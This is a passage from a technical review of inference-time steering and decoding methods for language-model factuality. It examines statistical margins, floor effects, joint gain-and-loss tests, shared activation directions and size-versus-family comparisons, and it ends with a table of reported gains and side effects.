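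The margin has to be set before the experimenter sees the results, because otherwise they could look at a 4-point loss and decide that 5 points are acceptable. Raj's capability-loss budgets serve as margins for MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, but GSM8K had no budget. Showing that an ability has been preserved also takes more data than people tend to expect. If steering changes a fifth of the answers and causes no net loss, an experimenter needs about 1,750 questions for an 80% chance of showing that any loss is smaller than the 3-point margin, which is more questions than GSM8K's test set contains. If it changes only a tenth, about 870 are enough.

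Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. Some of the methods lowered MMLU by 7 or 8 points on the two Llama models, but Goyal and Daumé describe these drops as not significant. This is surprising, because with 500 questions, even a test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.01 for an 8-point drop from 49%. They may have used a more cautious test, or one based on the variation between their three runs. Either way, an 8-point drop is poor evidence that the models kept their general knowledge.

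### Scores with no room to fall

In the same study, Gemma 2 2B scored zero on GSM8K before any steering, so steering could not lower its score. Goyal and Daumé explain that the model often found the right answer but did not write it in the format the grader required. The grading therefore produced this floor effect. LLaMA-7B also scored low in the DoLa experiments (10.8%), but probably because it couldn't solve most of the problems.

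They add that Gemma performed comparably with and without steering under more lenient grading. This result is more informative than a row of zeros, but without the scores and their intervals, it is hard to say how large a loss could have gone unnoticed.

Strict formatting requirements can also hide part of a loss. A model that solves 80% of the problems but writes only a quarter of its answers in the required format scores 20%. If steering lowers its true ability to 70%, then with the same formatting rate its score falls to 17.5%. The 10-point loss appears as a 2.5-point drop, which is usually too small to detect with 500 questions. Something like this may have happened with Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 19% on GSM8K without steering, well below the 31% of the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

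Arithmetic will seem to get worse if steering disrupts only the formatting, and to improve if steering makes the model follow the format more often.

An experimenter can guard against mistaking formatting errors for wrong answers by accepting any clearly stated final number and reporting how many answers the grader could read. *DecodeShare* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that figure, the average answer length, and how often the model ended its answers properly. It also tests the model in a forced-choice format, where the model only ranks the possible answers. Forced choice removes formatting errors, but it also removes the long written solution, so it can't replace a generation test.

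### Testing for a gain and a loss together

A trade-off consists of two changes, and a study has to establish both of them for the same intervention. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a different group from the developers of PruneCD, propose a "matched joint adverse-effect test" for the worry that better reasoning makes models less factual. With $\Delta R$ for the change in reasoning and $\Delta F$ for the change in factual reliability, the adverse effect is present if

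$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

Before the evaluation, the experimenter chooses the margins $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$, the smallest gain and loss that would matter. To establish the effect, the experimenter needs either a joint confidence region for the two changes that lies entirely beyond both margins, or one-sided intervals, adjusted for two comparisons, that each lie beyond their margin. For an inference-time intervention, the experimenter must keep the model and all other settings the same and test both versions on the same questions with the same evaluator. Reasoning also needs its own measure, because a longer chain of thought doesn't by itself mean better reasoning.

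Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and found none that met the test. None passed even without the requirements for margins and for reporting uncertainty, so the problem lies in the studies' design as well as their statistics. One study compared 12 separately trained systems whose data, rewards and training methods all varied together. Another made a cleaner comparison by switching a fixed Qwen3 model's thinking mode on and off, but it had no separate measure of reasoning. Yu and colleagues point out that a source that fails the test leaves the trade-off unresolved and does not show that there was no harm.

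They define the test only for a reasoning gain with a factual loss. Interventions that aim at factual accuracy need the mirror image:

$$\Delta F > \delta_F \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta R < -\delta_R$$

This standard is demanding. Suppose one steering vector produced the results in both worked examples, a 4-point factual gain on 500 questions and a 9.4-point arithmetic loss on 64 problems. Neither change is shown to exceed the 3-point margin, because the factual interval starts at +0.1 and the arithmetic interval ends at +1.0, even though many readers would call the result an obvious trade-off.

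None of the studies in the earlier sections clearly passes the mirrored test. Lin-AcT with 32 examples comes close on Gemma 2 2B, where it raised MC2 by 7.9 points but lowered MMLU almost to chance. However, MMLU measures knowledge more than reasoning, and nobody checked whether the model's written answers became more accurate. The supervised steering vector that Goyal and Daumé applied to Llama 3.1 8B also comes close. It lowered GSM8K by 17 points, but the measure it improved was agreement with false documents.

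### Why two studies disagree about GSM8K

Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering leaves arithmetic largely intact, while Raj found an average loss of 10 points. Their experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Goyal and Daumé | Raj |
|---|---|---|
| Models in both studies | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Other models | Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B |
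| Behaviours | Two, each steered in one direction | Seven, each steered in both directions |
| Choice of strength | Best balance between the target and a related behaviour | Largest effect on the behaviour within the 3-point limit |
| Tokens steered | One position, chosen from the last five | Every token of the answer |
| GSM8K problems | 500 | 64 |

The choice of models is unlikely to explain most of the gap. On the two models both studies used, Goyal and Daumé's results average to a GSM8K loss of only 1.3 points across five methods and two behaviours. Qwen's low starting score may have hidden some of the harm, but Llama's score rose slightly on average.

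The number of steered tokens is a more plausible cause. In a 200-token solution, Raj's method adds its vector about 200 times, while Goyal and Daumé add theirs once. They chose a single position because they expected it to disturb other abilities least.

The rule for choosing the strength probably matters as well. Raj chose the most effective strength that the three multiple-choice benchmarks allowed, which moves each setting towards that limit. Goyal and Daumé had no reason to increase the strength further once it began to damage the related behaviour. Their strengths of 0.5 to 5 can't be compared directly with Raj's, because the same number means a larger push when the vector is longer. Raj avoids this problem by measuring strength relative to the residual stream, and other studies would benefit from doing the same.

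The small sample makes Raj's figure imprecise, but it doesn't explain why the average was negative. The most likely explanation is that repeated, near-limit steering does reduce arithmetic ability, but 64 problems are too few to measure the size of the loss. Running Raj's vectors on all 1,319 test problems, once with steering at every token and once at a single position, could settle the question.

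### Needless edits and shared directions

One explanation for a real loss is that the intervention acts on problems where it has nothing to correct. A vector built from questions about popular misconceptions contains no information about how to add two numbers, so it can help with arithmetic only by accident. The remedy would be a trigger that leaves such problems alone. The compassion experiment gives this some support, since mirror steering left MMLU almost unchanged and uniform steering did not.

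A trigger can't fully solve the problem, because some questions need both facts and arithmetic. To work out how many years passed between the launch of Sputnik and the first Moon landing, a model has to recall 1957 and 1969 and then subtract. If the intervention helps with the dates but disrupts the subtraction, the model may get the answer wrong whether the intervention is on or off.

The other explanation is that the model uses some of the same directions for many tasks, so that a push meant for one also moves the others. Shao and colleagues looked for such directions in the activations that a model computes while it writes an answer. They distinguish this stage from the earlier one, in which the model reads the whole prompt in a single pass. Their procedure has four steps:

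1. Run prompts from several tasks, 128 for each, and record one layer's activations at every generated token.
2. Subtract each task's average, pool the results, and use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most.
3. Keep the directions that account for at least 0.1% of the variation in every task. These form the columns of a matrix $Q$.
4. Remove them while the model writes, and see how many answers change.

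The removal step, with $h$ for the activations, is

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\, QQ^\top h$$

where α = 1 removes the shared part completely. In one experiment at layer 10, removing 48 directions lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average over seven question-answering tasks. Removing 48 random directions changed it by only 0.3 points, and removing 48 that Shao and colleagues had found while the model read the prompt changed it by 0.2.

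StrategyQA was the only task whose score didn't fall, rising from 49.6% to 52.8%. But its questions have yes-or-no answers, so the initial score was no better than guessing. This is another floor effect, and without it the average loss would have been larger.

Removing random directions is a weak comparison because activations vary little along most of them. Shao and colleagues therefore also removed unshared directions that carry as much of the activations' energy as the shared ones. Accuracy stayed close to normal, which is much better evidence that the shared directions in particular matter.

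The role of the shared directions is less clear. A classifier using 29 of the 32 shared directions from Llama 2 7B recognised digits very well and equation symbols fairly well, which fits the idea that steering along them could disturb arithmetic. But when Shao and colleagues put the shared part back after removing it, a copy from a different question restored the answers about as often as the original did. The shared part also changed little from one token to the next. Perhaps much of it is a nearly constant offset that later layers depend on, in which case removing it would break the model but provide little evidence about shared reasoning. Replacing the shared part with its average, instead of removing it, would test this.

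Steering vectors overlap with these directions. Shao and colleagues measured the overlap as $\lVert Q^\top v\rVert / \lVert v\rVert$, which is 0 if the vector $v$ has no component in the shared directions and 1 if it lies entirely within them. The overlap was about 0.4 for vectors on three tasks with two possible answers. A random vector would score around 0.1 if $Q$ held 32 to 48 of 4,096 dimensions, as it did in the other experiments.

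Subtracting the overlap from the vector had mixed results. For each task, Shao and colleagues measured the steering effect under the least favourable prompt wording. After the subtraction, this effect fell by a quarter on one task, fell slightly on another, and rose from just below zero to just above it on the third. They call the subtraction a diagnostic and not a general repair.

Shao and colleagues did not run the experiment that would matter most here, which is to test whether vectors with more overlap cause larger losses in other abilities and whether subtracting the overlap prevents those losses. Huang warns that the effect of deleting a whole set of directions may not predict the effect of moving a short distance within it, which is all that steering does.

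The two explanations are compatible, and one experiment could measure how much each contributes. It would compare the original vector with a version that has the shared directions removed, each with and without a trigger, at strengths that give the same factual gain. If needless edits cause the loss, the trigger should remove most of it. If the shared directions cause it, the modified vector should do less damage even when it is applied to every token. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much damage any change of that size does.

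*DecodeShare* also compared two ways of ranking 32 CAA vectors. Rankings based on activations from the prompt had a correlation of −0.37 with how useful the vectors were during generation, while rankings based on generation itself had a correlation of 0.70. Developers choosing between vectors should therefore test them while the model is writing answers, since that is how people will use them.

### Model size or model family?

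To test whether these interventions harm small models more than large ones, an experimenter needs several sizes from one family, trained as similarly as possible, with the intervention tuned separately for each. Any pattern across sizes then has to appear in at least one other family. Comparing a 2B Gemma with an 8B Llama doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two also differ in training data, architecture and chat training. Comparing models of equal size from different families would show the effect of family.

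Losses should also be compared with each model's original lead over guessing, which scores 25% on MMLU. Lin-AcT with 32 examples lowered MMLU by 15 points on Qwen-7B and by 29 on Qwen-1.5B, so the larger model lost about 31% of its lead and the smaller one about 80%. This is the clearest sign of a size effect in the studies above, but the effect depended on the method and the number of examples. With 1,024 examples, both models lost less than a point, as they did with LinEAS.

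Other comparisons within a family don't show the same pattern. ITI, DoLa and ICD made Llama 2 Chat less faithful to its documents at both 7B and 13B. PruneCD raised GSM8K scores by 3 to 5 points on Llama models of 1B, 3B and 8B. In the only same-family pair in Goyal and Daumé's study, the supervised steering vector lowered MMLU by 27 points on Llama 3.1 8B but raised it by 1 point on Llama 3.2 3B. The other four methods showed no such gap, so the difference may be due more to the particular vector used on the 8B model than to model size.

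The evidence for differences between families and generations is stronger. DoLa badly lowered Gemma 2 2B's FACTOR scores but raised those of Phi-2, which is nearly the same size. Of the seven small models in Da Silva and colleagues' retest, only the original LLaMA clearly improved on both TruthfulQA and FACTOR. Raj's models are all in this range too, so that study can't show whether size matters. A result on one model may therefore not carry over to another with the same number of parameters.

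### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases, with changes in percentage points unless noted. The gains can't be ranked because the benchmarks and scoring rules differ.

| Intervention and model | Gain on the target | Measured side effect | Not tested or not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, LLaMA-7B | True and informative answers +11.8 | Perplexity on web text from 8.7 to 11.1 | Written reasoning |
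| FLORAIN, Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA MC2 +4.7 | Perplexity up about 14% | General knowledge and reasoning |
| LinEAS with 32 examples, Qwen-7B | TruthfulQA MC1 +2.3 | MMLU −0.4 | Written answers and arithmetic |
| Lin-AcT with 32 examples, Gemma 2 2B | TruthfulQA MC2 +7.9 | MMLU −25.4 | Written answers and arithmetic |
| DoLa, LLaMA-7B | TruthfulQA MC1 +6.6 | GSM8K −0.3 | Arithmetic loss, since the model started at 10.8% |
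| DoLa, Gemma 2 2B | TruthfulQA MC1 +7.2, possibly inflated by the scoring | FACTOR news −21.2 | Arithmetic |
| PruneCD, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | True and informative answers +41.7, many of them explained refusals | GSM8K +4.3 | Arithmetic at the strength used for TruthfulQA |
| CAA hallucination vector, four 7B and 8B models | Probability of the true TruthfulQA option +4.2 to +9.2 on three models, no clear change on one | GSM8K −10.2 on average over all seven behaviours | Arithmetic loss from the hallucination vector alone |
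| Context-aware decoding, GPT-Neo 2.7B | Natural Questions with a correct document +8.0 | False names copied from documents +22.1 | Arithmetic and general knowledge |
| Steering towards documents, Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement with false documents +17 to +22 | Accuracy with distractors −21 to −25, GSM8K −17 to +3 | Correct documents |
| Key Path Identification, Llama 3 8B | Agreement with conflicting documents +72.5 | GSM8K −5.2, MMLU unchanged | Documents that don't answer the question |
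| LITO, Llama 2 7B Chat | Truthfulness-accuracy score on Natural Questions +9.6 | Some accuracy lost to refusals | Arithmetic and general knowledge |
| Minimal Test-Time Intervention, Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro +1.4 to +1.8 | No loss on the mathematics tests | Recall of facts |
| Decoding with abstention, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Wrong answers on Natural Questions −5.0, compared with adaptive contrastive decoding | Right answers −10.1 | Long answers and calculations |
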